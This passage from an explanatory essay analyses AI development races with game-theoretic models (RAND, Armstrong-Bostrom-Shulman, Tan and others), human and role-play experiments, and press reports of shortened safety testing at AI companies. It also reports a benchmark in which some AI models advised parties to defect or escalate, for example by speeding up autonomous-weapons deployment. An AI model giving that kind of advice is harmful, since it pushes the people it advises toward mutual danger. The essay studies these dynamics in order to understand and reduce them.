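Even past the threshold, restraint is wise only if the rival is likely enough to hold back too, and a side that has only just crossed it needs a great deal of assurance. With the payoffs above and a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, restraint has the higher expected payoff if the chance that the rival builds is below 56 per cent. With a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance that the rival builds must be below 19 per cent.

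Ikaxas correctly points out that the payoff for losing, *L*, does not appear in the formula for *p*\*, so fear of a rival's victory, however great, cannot turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. But *L* does affect how much trust restraint requires, so a government that fears losing could accept everything in Ikaxas's post and still build. If losing were as bad as catastrophe (−9 instead of −1), a side that put the danger at 20 per cent should hold back only if the rival's chance of building were below 20 per cent, rather than below 56 per cent.

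How bad losing would be depends on the winner's values as much as on its power. Grace doubts that a rival who kept control of its AI would be so terrible, because she thinks almost any humans with access to that much intelligence would have a similar chance of creating a good future. Her friends replied that the other side might be more foolish and make permanent a version of its values that it hadn't fully thought through.

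### When somebody will build it in any case

Abraham and colleagues, in their study for RAND, use a game in which restraint means something milder. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects precautions. Exactly one of them will develop AGI, whatever they choose. The game has four quantities:

- *A* is the payoff to the country that develops AGI first.
- *B* is the payoff to the other country, which still gets some benefit from the technology.
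- *x* is the chance that a country at the baseline pace comes first against one that accelerates. It lies between 0 and 0.5.
- *c* is the cost to each country if either of them accelerates, whether through loss of control, new weapons or war.

If both countries choose the same pace, each has a 50 per cent chance of coming first. Mutual restraint is therefore worth 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* to each, and mutual acceleration is worth the same minus *c*. A country that accelerates alone gets (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*, and its cautious rival gets *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c*. The first of these exceeds the value of mutual restraint, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma, when

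(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is the extra chance of winning that comes from speed, multiplied by the difference between winning and losing. The right side, *c*, is the loss from added danger. If *c* is larger, the game is what RAND calls a coordination game and others call a stag hunt. If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.3, speed is worth 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, and the type of game depends on whether *c* is above or below 1.6.

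| Shared cost, *c* | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 6 | 5 | 3.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2 | 5.6 | 6 | 4 | 2.4 | Stag hunt |

As in the LessWrong model, mutual building is an equilibrium in both rows. A country that did not accelerate against an accelerating rival would lose 1.6 in either case.

A greater fear of losing has different effects in the two models. In RAND's game, if coming second meant subjugation, with a payoff of −10 instead of 2, speed would be worth 0.2 × 20 = 4, and a shared cost of 2 would no longer be enough to prevent a prisoner's dilemma. The same change would not affect the threshold in Ikaxas's game, because if both players show restraint, nobody builds superintelligence and nobody loses. In RAND's game the technology arrives regardless, so two cautious countries each still face an even chance of coming second, and either can improve its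 odds by cheating. A treaty that only slowed development would therefore leave a motive for cheating that a treaty to halt it would remove.

RAND's formula also shows that countries have less reason to skip precautions that slow them down only a little. If a careful country still had a 45 per cent chance of beating a reckless one, speed would be worth only 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, and even a shared loss of 1 would make the game a stag hunt. Abraham and colleagues also analyse a repeated version of the game, in which the profits that countries earn before AGI arrives matter too.

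### When a second builder adds to the danger

Both models assume that premise 4 is true. In each, if the rival is already building, one's own building adds nothing to the danger of catastrophe. Ikaxas argues that the first superintelligence could defeat any later one or prevent it from appearing, so only the winner's AI has to be under control. In RAND's model, the shared cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do.

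In a comment below the post, Ikaxas accepts that the result changes if the loser's AI can also cause a catastrophe. Suppose each AI is equally likely to cause one, independently of the other. If the chance is 20 per cent for each AI, mutual building carries a 36 per cent chance of catastrophe, and its payoff falls from −1.8 to −3.24. Restraining alone is still worth −2.6, so it is better to hold back even if the rival builds, as in the game of harmony, and premise 4 is false. At 5 per cent for each AI, premise 4 remains true, since mutual building is worth −0.88 and restraining alone −1.4. Premise 4 becomes false above one chance in nine, or about 11 per cent. The prisoner's dilemma ends at 10 per cent, so the stag hunt, which covered everything from 10 per cent upwards, now covers only the range from 10 to about 11 per cent.

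RAND's game changes in a similar way if two accelerating countries are more dangerous than one, a possibility Abraham and colleagues mention as a limitation. If the second country's acceleration lowers each country's payoff by a further 2, and *c* is 1, mutual acceleration is worth 3 and restraining alone is worth 3.4. The game is then chicken, which Abraham and colleagues otherwise consider unrealistic for AGI, and premise 4 is false here too.

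Whether premise 4 is true therefore depends on how much more dangerous a world with two reckless builders is than a world with one, and "they will build it anyway" does not settle that. If the first superintelligence quickly takes control of events, a second project makes little difference unless it hurries the first. If many powerful systems exist side by side for years, each badly controlled one is another chance for something to go wrong. The argument for building depends on the assumption that victory would be fast and decisive, since that is what would make losing intolerable. An additional builder is also less dangerous under that assumption, so a defender of premise 4 is at least consistent in claiming both that losing would be intolerable and that a second builder adds little danger.

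A cautious side may also be able to make its rival safer. Grace describes a case in which AI that escapes control has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and the same chance of locking the world into something mediocre. The rival puts all its effort into speed. In Grace's model, the other player should put all its effort into safety, even though it then has no chance of winning. Half of its safety work also benefits the rival, and a fairly safe victory for the rival is better than an unsafe one of its own. This result depends on the rival using the work. A company that published a cheap method of controlling AI could reasonably expect others to copy it, but they would be less likely to adopt an expensive precaution.

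### A leader that pauses while the laggard races

The players so far have been equals, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives one state a lead. Each state either races or pauses. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe for everyone. If a pausing state wins, there is no such risk. A safe win is worth 1. Losing to a safe winner is worth between 0, if the winner takes everything, and 1, if the loser shares fully in the benefits.

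Four outcomes are possible. In "Preemption" both states race. "Trust" has two equilibria, one in which both race and one in which both pause. In "Subversion" the leader pauses and the laggard races. In "Safe Harmony" both pause. Which one occurs depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the value of a safe win. The formulas in the paper's appendix give the following ranges when the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about whether the technology is possible. The strong leader in the last column would win 88 per cent of the time if both states followed the same policy.

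| Outcome | Badness of catastrophe, evenly matched states | Badness of catastrophe, strong leader |
|---|---|---|
| Both race (Preemption) | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Both race or both pause (Trust) | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Leader pauses, laggard races (Subversion) | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause (Safe Harmony) | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

Suppose a safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe −2. The laggard has a 12 per cent chance of winning if both states pause and a 38 per cent chance if it races while the leader pauses. Racing is worth 0.21 to it and pausing 0.12, so it races. The leader knows this and pauses anyway. Racing too would raise its chance of winning from 62 to 88 per cent, but would also add a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe to the wins it would have had safely by pausing. Pausing is therefore worth 0.51 to it and racing 0.45. For this leader premise 4 is false,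 even though premise 1 is true and the laggard is certain to race.

In this model, "pausing" means developing AI very carefully, not halting. A state that pauses keeps a good chance of winning, and when both pause, one of them still builds a safe superintelligence. If a paused leader stopped development and the laggard was sure to win, pausing would be worth −0.3 to the leader, and it would race. Roussel and colleagues make a good argument that a state with a long lead can be cautious, but a much weaker one for the moratorium in their subtitle.

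The 15 per cent figure comes from surveys. Median estimates of the chance of human extinction are often around 5 per cent, but between 38 and 51 per cent of more than 2,700 researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, so 15 per cent is a defensible reading. However, the surveys covered the danger from advanced AI in general, not how much of it a pause would remove. In the model, a pause removes all of it. If racing carried a 5 per cent risk and a correspondingly smaller gain in speed, evenly matched states could settle on a pause only if catastrophe were 2.9 times as bad as a safe win is good, instead of 1.6 times.

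More doubt about whether superintelligence is possible makes pausing easier, because a sprint is less likely to succeed. Doubling the model's measure of this uncertainty lowers the figure for evenly matched states from 1.6 to about 0.8. The figure also falls to about 0.8 if the loser keeps 30 per cent of the value of winning, because there is less to gain from winning.

Governments' decisions depend more on their beliefs about the danger than on the danger itself. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm of losing control is rising. They cite the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which drew over 30,000 signatures, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that November, and the network of national AI safety institutes that followed. But signing a declaration is easy for a government, and the Trump administration has since made "winning the race" official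 policy. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language essay on the same model from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the harms.

### What winning is worth to the people who decide

The threshold *p*\* depends on the ratio between the value of winning and the cost of catastrophe, and company and government leaders may weigh these very differently from the people they put at risk. Someone who thinks victory means shaping the whole future according to the right values might consider it as good as extinction is bad. The threshold would then be 50 per cent, as Ash said. Grace points out in the TIME article that whether Meta beats Microsoft hardly matters to most people, but it matters a great deal to researchers and investors who hope for fame or money.

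Some may also hope that superintelligence will cure ageing in time to save them. Grace listed this among the unspoken reasons for not wanting to slow down, since a delay that does no harm to future generations could mean death for people alive today. Ikaxas thinks that the heads of AI companies may well take this into account, but that government leaders currently do not. For someone with this hope, mutual restraint is worth less than 0, because it probably means dying of old age. If it is worth −3, the threshold in the LessWrong model rises from 10 to 40 per cent. And if the chance of catastrophe is below 33 per cent, this person prefers mutual building to mutual restraint, so the game is a deadlock and the rival is only an excuse for building.

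Governments are not single players. Roussel and colleagues note that an American administration also plays a game against the other party, with an election every four years. A race that brought growth before the election and danger after it could suit the administration even if it was bad for the country.

### When leaders disagree about the danger

None of these models allows the two sides to estimate the danger differently, which may be their most serious omission. In the earlier case, where catastrophe is worth −9 and the threshold is 10 per cent, suppose one leader thinks the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent and the other thinks it is 20. The optimist has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and builds whatever the pessimist does. The pessimist has the payoffs of a stag hunt and builds because the optimist will. By the pessimist's estimate, both sides end up with −1.8 when they could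 have had 0. Persuading the more cautious side achieves nothing here, because the outcome depends on the less cautious one.

Leaders are likely to disagree widely about the risk of catastrophe from AI. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio put it at 20 per cent in 2023. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a survey from the same year in which 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. If leaders were drawn at random from those respondents, the chance that all of them would put the risk at 10 per cent or more would be about 14 per cent for two leaders and less than 1 per cent for five.

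*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* relates this to the "unilateralist's curse". When each of several actors can take a dangerous step alone, the one who most underestimates the danger is likely to do so, even if all of them mean well and most judge the danger correctly.

Leaders do not form their opinions independently, though. They read much of the same research, and a frightening accident could move all their estimates at once. Evidence that raised the optimist's estimate from 5 to 20 per cent would turn the game into a stag hunt, even if the technology and the prize stayed the same.

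Each side would also have to know that the other had changed its mind. Ikaxas's payoffs are common knowledge, but a real leader has to guess a rival's estimate from speeches and budgets. A rival who wanted others to slow down would also have reason to exaggerate its fears.

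## Giving up safety for speed

The games in the previous section treat the chance of catastrophe as a fixed property of the technology. But it also depends on how carefully developers work, and working carefully takes time. A developer that fears disaster may still skip a test if the delay could let a rival finish first. Its rival can reason the same way, so both may take more risks even though neither fears disaster any less.

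### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) turns this worry into a short mathematical model. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and *μ*, and then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

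A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions, so *μ* measures how much capability matters by comparison. If *μ* is 10, the most capable team will usually win however careful it is, but if *μ* is 0.1, a team can nearly always win by being a little less careful than the others.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. Enmity is 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins and 1 for a team that considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

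Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now one team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*.

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to it on average and a rival's victory is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, a difference of *es*. The expected gain is therefore *εes*/*μ*.
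- If it was going to win anyway, which has a probability of 1/*n*, a disaster is now more likely by *ε*. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*.

The team keeps cutting as long as the gain is larger than the loss. The gain shrinks as *s* falls, because an unsafe victory is worth less, and the cutting stops when *es*/*μ* = 1/*n*. That gives

*s* = *μ*/(*en*), and a probability of disaster of 1 − *μ*/(*en*)

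If *μ* is at least as large as *en*, the teams take full precautions and the probability of disaster is zero. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams have a 50 per cent chance of disaster and five teams have an 80 per cent chance. Lowering *e* to 0.5 reduces the chance to zero for two teams and 60 per cent for five.

The teams gain nothing by taking this risk, because they all cut their precautions equally and each has the same chance of winning as before. With two teams and *e* = 1, each team's expected payoff is 0.25, but it would be 0.5 if both took full precautions.

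The defensive argument supports a high *e*, since under that argument a rival's victory is comparable to catastrophe or worse. In the LessWrong model of the previous section, fear of losing did not affect the threshold at which the prisoner's dilemma ends, but here it directly affects the danger. If two teams raised their estimate of *e* from 0.5 to 1, they would go from complete safety to an even chance of disaster, with the same technology and abilities.

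But nobody has measured *μ* for AI, and the results depend heavily on it. With *μ* = 2 instead of 1, two teams with *e* = 1 would take full precautions. The model can show the direction of each factor's effect, but its percentages are not forecasts.

It also assumes that precautions only slow a team down. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that spending on safety is hard to separate from spending on quality. A model that leaks its users' data or ignores their instructions is a bad product, so fierce competition should make companies work harder to prevent many kinds of accident. The paper finds signs of neglect mainly in catastrophic risks. Customers can punish a company for a chatbot that insults them, but they can't easily compare how well companies prevent disasters that have never happened.

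### What developers know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams with more information can be more dangerous. Suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Cutting precautions improves a weak team's odds of winning as much as a strong team's, but the weak team seldom bears the added danger because it wins only when its rivals are even weaker. Weak teams therefore cut precautions the most. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1, each chooses a safety level of half its capability. The most capable possible team chooses 0.5, the level both teams chose when neither knew even its own capability, and every other team chooses less.

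If all capabilities are public, the leader's choice of safety level depends on the gap, *Δ*, between it and the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety to just under *s* − *Δ*, which is also what winning would then be worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the runner-up. The runner-up has no reason to overtake if (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − *Δ*, so the leader can set its safety as high as *Δ*/*e*. With *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead takes so few precautions that the chance of disaster is 90 per cent, and two teams that are exactly level take none.

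The model's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity, *e* | Importance of capability, *μ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 per cent | 67 per cent | 67 per cent |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 33 per cent | 42 per cent |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 56 per cent | 42 per cent |

Ignorance is safest in every row. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge in the second row but less dangerous in the third, because it can also reduce the pressure to race. When *e* is 0.5, a leader that can see it is 0.5 ahead takes full precautions, whereas one that knows only its own strength has to allow for the possibility that a rival is close behind.

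In this model the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Its model has two states, and a state with a lead of *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*md*)), where *e* is here the mathematical constant 2.718 and *m* measures how decisive small leads are. When *m* is 1, a lead of 0.5 gives a 62 per cent chance of winning. When *m* is 6, it gives 95 per cent. In the case the paper plots, public knowledge is the more dangerous kind only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, a small cut in safety raises a state's chances so little that even closely matched rivals are reluctant to make it, and the calming effect of large gaps is stronger.

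Emery-Xu and colleagues expect *m* to be high when developers know what to do and only need to do it faster. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries kept publishing their results. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly well when it would have a bomb, and it began working in secret and spending huge sums. AI companies that expect more computing power to reliably produce better models are in a similar position. They also learn from public tests every few weeks how close their rivals are, and in a decisive race this is the most dangerous information for them to have.

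*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies can sometimes hold each other to a slower pace. Hidden capabilities make this harder, because each company needs to see that the other is still holding back. This is compatible with Armstrong's result, since his teams have no shared restraint to protect.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. If the loser runs risky tests too, each side's precautions protect it less, so each side takes fewer. With *e* = 1, *μ* = 1, no information and a race in which a small lead is enough to win, the chance of disaster rises from 50 per cent when only the winner's safety counts to 75 per cent when both sides' safety counts equally. In this model, a second builder adds a source of accidents, as in the previous section, and also makes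 the first builder less careful.

### The distance to the finish and the number of competitors

Developers have less reason to be careful in a race that will end soon than in one that will last for decades. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* using evolutionary game theory, which models which behaviours spread when players tend to copy whoever is doing well. In their model, two developers race for a prize. A developer that skips precautions works *v* times as fast as a safe one, but has a probability *p* of a disaster in which it loses everything.

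If the prize is close, it outweighs anything the developers earn along the way. Two unsafe developers reach it *v* times as fast as two safe ones, and each keeps its share with probability 1 − *p*. Both would therefore do better to be safe when *v*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or

*p* > 1 − 1/*v*

Safe behaviour spreads only under a stricter condition. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one. A safe developer gets half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. If each is equally likely to meet either kind, the unsafe developer wins three times as much, before any allowance for speed and disaster. Safety prevails only if

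*p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*)

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds for *p* are 33 and 78 per cent. Between these values, developers would all be better off if they all took precautions, but the unsafe ones take over. In simulations, developers that always skipped precautions made up 81 per cent of the population on average when *p* was 75 per cent, and disappeared when it was 90 per cent.

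Starting out safe and then copying the rival's last move is known to do well in long games, but it fails in a short race because the rival's head start in the first round decides the winner. When the finish is a million steps away, the income from each step matters more than the final prize, and copying works well. In that longer race, with *p* still at 75 per cent, the share of developers that always skipped precautions fell to between 13 and 20 per cent. Han and colleagues conclude that announcing the imminent arrival of AGI may itself make developers less careful.

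The number of developers matters too, as it did in Armstrong's model. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, studied companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total is spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster when it comes. Above a certain number, companies keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda's reason, given in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, is that staying out would not protect a company from a rival's catastrophe.

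In this model, the arrival of OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI would have made the race more dangerous even if all three cared about safety as much as Google did. But this result assumes a fixed pool of resources, and the newcomers raised a great deal of new money. In the model, extra money always brings AGI sooner, but it pays for enough safety work to lower the risk of disaster only when few companies are competing.

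Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a company which can credibly commit itself to caution may gain by it, because its competitors respond by slowing down. The same thing happens in Armstrong's model. Take two teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1 that don't know their capabilities, and let one of them take full precautions:

| | Careful team's chance of winning | Rival's safety | Chance of disaster | Careful team's payoff |
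|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither team commits itself | 50 per cent | 0.5 | 50 per cent | 0.25 |
| One takes full precautions, rival does not react | 12.5 per cent | 0.5 | 44 per cent | 0.125 |
| One takes full precautions, rival makes its best reply | 33 per cent | 0.82 | 12 per cent | 0.33 |

The middle row shows the outcome people fear when they say that a company's caution would only help a reckless rival win. This fear assumes that the rival won't change its behaviour. In the last row, the rival can be more careful because it no longer fears being undercut, and both teams do better than before. But the rival has to believe the careful team's commitment, which that team would be tempted to break.

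### Experiments with people

Models like these assume that players calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people actually behave in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 338 people online to play companies in a two-player race. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round from then on, and nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental currency. But the winner could lose everything in a "setback", whose probability depended on how often they had chosen unsafe development. For a winner who had chosen it in every round, the probability was 10, 60 or 90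 per cent, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. People in the 90 per cent group did not behave more safely than those in the 60 per cent group, and people's general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices.

The design may explain the first failure. A tiny lead was enough to win the race, and a player could get one by choosing unsafe development just once. In a nine-round race in the 90 per cent group, a player who did this against a rival who never did would win the whole prize with only a 10 per cent chance of a setback. In the 60 per cent group the chance would be about 7 per cent, which is hardly different.

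The study's title comes from an analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han carried out afterwards. The clearest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. Among players who had just chosen safe development and were level with their rival, the odds of switching to unsafe development were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe development. The evidence that falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, the one who was behind was more likely to switch, but the result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe rival, the estimates suggest that those who were behind were slightly less likely to choose it again.

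Every participant had a competitor, so the experiment cannot show that competition made people less careful. The setback also hit only the player who took the risk, whereas a developer whose AI could harm everyone would bear only part of the harm, and so has less reason to be careful than these players had. But the players, who could lose only their earnings from an online game, had much less at stake than a company that could be sued or shut down, let alone one whose staff think they might die. The experiment is better evidence of how people react to a rival's last move than of how much danger they would accept.

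*Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing exercise, has more realistic players but weaker controls. Teams represent governments and companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn, they divide their research effort and choose policies, some in secret, until someone develops AI that could transform society as much as the steam engine did. A roll of the dice then usually determines whether that AI is safe. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on 43 games that three of them ran between 2020 and 2024.

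Companies in the game typically stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it low priority in their own research. Some secretly broke treaties they had signed. Often several teams reached the most advanced AI in the same final turn, and each had to make a separate safety roll, so one bad roll could ruin the outcome for all of them. Good endings almost always required rivals to coordinate.

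Many of the players knew the dangers well, so ignorance of the risk doesn't explain the racing well. In at least 10 games, more than half of the players worked on AI development or governance, and five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI. But the players were acting as executives and presidents, and may have done what they imagined such people would do. The facilitators had also designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments stepped in, and they decided the outcomes of many moves. Their findings come from their own recollections, with written records of only 17 of the 43 games. The games are therefore more useful for identifying what could go wrong than for estimating how often it would.

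### AI models as players

People increasingly ask AI models for advice, and may ask them about races. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 1,535 scenarios in which two parties each choose between two actions, and asked what one party should do. In one scenario, a defence minister and a rival must each either accept limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. Grok 4.1 Fast advised the minister to speed up deployment, while Claude Opus 4.5 advised accepting the limits.

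Each model advised both sides separately. The table shows how often the advice led to the best result for the two sides together, which in these three games is usually mutual restraint.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98 per cent | 70 per cent | 92 per cent |
| GPT-5.2 | 59 per cent | 31 per cent | 91 per cent |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18 per cent | 85 per cent | 91 per cent |
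| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8 per cent | 26 per cent | 87 per cent |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 per cent | 20 per cent | 54 per cent |
| Average of all 15 | 47 per cent | 57 per cent | 77 per cent |

Only some of this follows game theory. Gemini 3 Flash restrained itself mainly where restraint could improve its payoff, but Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2 did so more often in the prisoner's dilemma, where it never does, than in the stag hunt. The wording also made a large difference. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and showed the models only the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the models chose the selfish move about 91 per cent of the time. An official who describes AI development to a model as a prisoner's dilemma, with numbers, may therefore get more aggressive advice than one who describes what could happen.

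A trusted mediator, who privately recommended an action to each side, raised the share of best results by 31 percentage points across all the games. But promises sometimes backfired. In the game of chicken, models that heard the other side would give way often pressed on, and collisions rose from 6 per cent of games to 26 per cent with messages and 38 per cent with contracts.

Each decision was a one-off, with no history between the players and no reputation to protect. Another model wrote the scenarios, and many of them had nothing to do with building AI. Companies have since replaced most of the models tested. The models also differed so much that the results are better evidence about how each company trained its model than about races in general.

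### Shortened safety tests

Evidence from real companies is harder to get, since they rarely publish how long they spent on testing or why. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* mentions a growing number of stories about leading companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. Most of the best-known stories come from journalists who spoke to employees or saw internal messages.

The success of ChatGPT in late 2022 set off the first of them. The New York Times reported in April 2023 that two Google employees who reviewed AI products had tried to stop the release of the company's chatbot, Bard, because they thought it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Google had released it in March. The newspaper also quoted an email in which a Microsoft executive, Sam Schillace, called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about things that the company could fix later. He argued that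 the first company to release a product would win in the long term just because it had started first. The email is rare written evidence of the motive in Armstrong's model.

In May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that could talk and respond to images. According to The Washington Post, OpenAI squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date, and invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. One employee told the newspaper that "we basically failed at the process". OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams. OpenAI launched the model one day before Google's annual developer conference, and The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had wanted to launch before the conference.

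The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers less than a week to examine its new model, o3. Testers had six months to examine GPT-4, and one of them said they found some of that model's dangerous capabilities only after two months. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

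The change from GPT-4 to o3 fits what Armstrong's model would predict for a leader whose rivals can see how far ahead it is. OpenAI had a comfortable lead when it was testing GPT-4, and by 2025 several companies were close behind. But companies were also releasing models more often, so each one differed less from the last, and automated tests that run overnight can replace weeks of work by hand. Shorter tests are not always worse, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much it would have shortened its tests without competitors.

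Haste can also continue after the race that caused it has ended. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention that Manhattan Project physicists feared a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and partly blame uncertainty about Germany's progress for the decision to continue. Calculations had shown that such a fire was very improbable, but some physicists remained uneasy until the first test, which took place after Germany had surrendered.

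The competitor in the Microsoft and GPT-4o cases was another American company, although advocates of the defensive argument usually name China as the reason American developers cannot slow down. The pressure these reports describe came largely from other American companies, and the US government could have set a minimum testing period for all of them.

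## Whether greater danger stops a race under way

The games so far have mostly been about whether to start racing, but many people who make the defensive argument say that the race has already begun and that dropping out would be foolish. In several models, a great enough danger makes somebody stop, though in one recent model it never does. The models differ mainly in their assumptions about what happens if one side holds back.

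### Why the cost of catastrophe can cancel out

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher David Tan describes two states that could each deploy AGI at any moment. Whoever deploys first is the leader, and the game ends there. With probability *π* the AI is safe, and the leader gets its value, *V*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each side *D*. The leader also pays an investment cost, *I*. If the leader takes the whole prize, the payoffs are:

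- Leading is worth *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*.
- Following is worth −(1 − *π*)*D*.

The term (1 − *π*)*D* appears in the payoffs from both leading and following, so the difference between them is *πV* − *I*, whatever the size of *D*. Suppose the AI is worth 20, the investment costs 4, the AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and a catastrophe causes a loss of 100. Leading is worth 16 − 20 − 4 = −8 and following −20, so leading is better by 12. If a catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000, leading is worth −188 and following −200, so leading is still better by 12.

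Both sides would get 0 if nobody deployed. The leader loses 8 by deploying but does so anyway, because it expects to lose 20 if its rival deploys first. Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region". In the example, it covers any AI worth between 5 and 30. If a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000, it covers any AI worth between 5 and 255. The upper end rises because a more dangerous AI has to be worth more to justify the risk, but the lower end stays at 5, so nobody deploys any sooner than before.

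Much of this loss comes from rushing. In Tan's model, safety research continues until deployment, and doubling the time spent on it would cut the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 4 per cent. The leader would then gain 11.2 from an AI worth 20 and the follower would lose 4, so the two together would gain. But neither side can take the extra time if it expects the other to deploy first.

An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes the argument in plain words and, like Hunter Ash, contrasts AGI with nuclear deterrence. Between nuclear powers, the harm from a catastrophe does not cancel out. Waiting is worth about 0, so the worse a war would be, the less attractive it is to strike first. The article explains the race by the fear that defeat would be even worse than the risk of extinction, but the formal model produces a race without assuming that fear. In the model, the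 follower only misses the prize when the leader's AI is safe.

### What the cancellation depends on

Both of Tan's payoffs assume that somebody deploys. If the rival might also wait, the size of the loss from a catastrophe matters again. When that loss is 100, leading is better than waiting only if the rival is more than 40 per cent likely to deploy. When it is 1,000, the likelihood has to be above 94 per cent. Greater danger is therefore a reason to wait, unless one is practically certain that the rival will deploy.

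Tan's model treats the opponent's acceleration as given, whereas the RAND study by Abraham and colleagues describes a choice made before the race begins. Tan's result therefore assumes the strongest form of premise 1, that a rival will build anyway. It is easier to be that certain when there are many competitors, since only one of them has to deploy.

The cancellation also occurs only if both sides are equally careful and the first deployment settles everything. The table shows the advantage of leading over holding back when one of these assumptions changes and the other numbers stay the same. A negative number means that holding back is better.

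| Situation | Catastrophe costs 100 | Catastrophe costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Rival is certain to deploy and equally careful | 12 | 12 |
| Rival has an even chance of deploying | 2 | −88 |
| Own AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, rival's has 70 | 22 | 112 |
| Own AI has a 70 per cent chance of being safe, rival's has 80 | 0 | −90 |
| Rival deploys even if it comes second, adding a separate 20 per cent risk | −7.2 | −151.2 |

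Tan calls the extra incentive in the third row the "saviour premium". If developers trust themselves more than their rivals, they have more reason to hurry when they think a catastrophe would be worse. The fourth row covers the opposite case, which Tan does not discuss. A developer who admitted to being less careful than its rival should let the rival win, but few are likely to admit it. If both sides think they are the more careful one, both speed up, though at least one of them is wrong.

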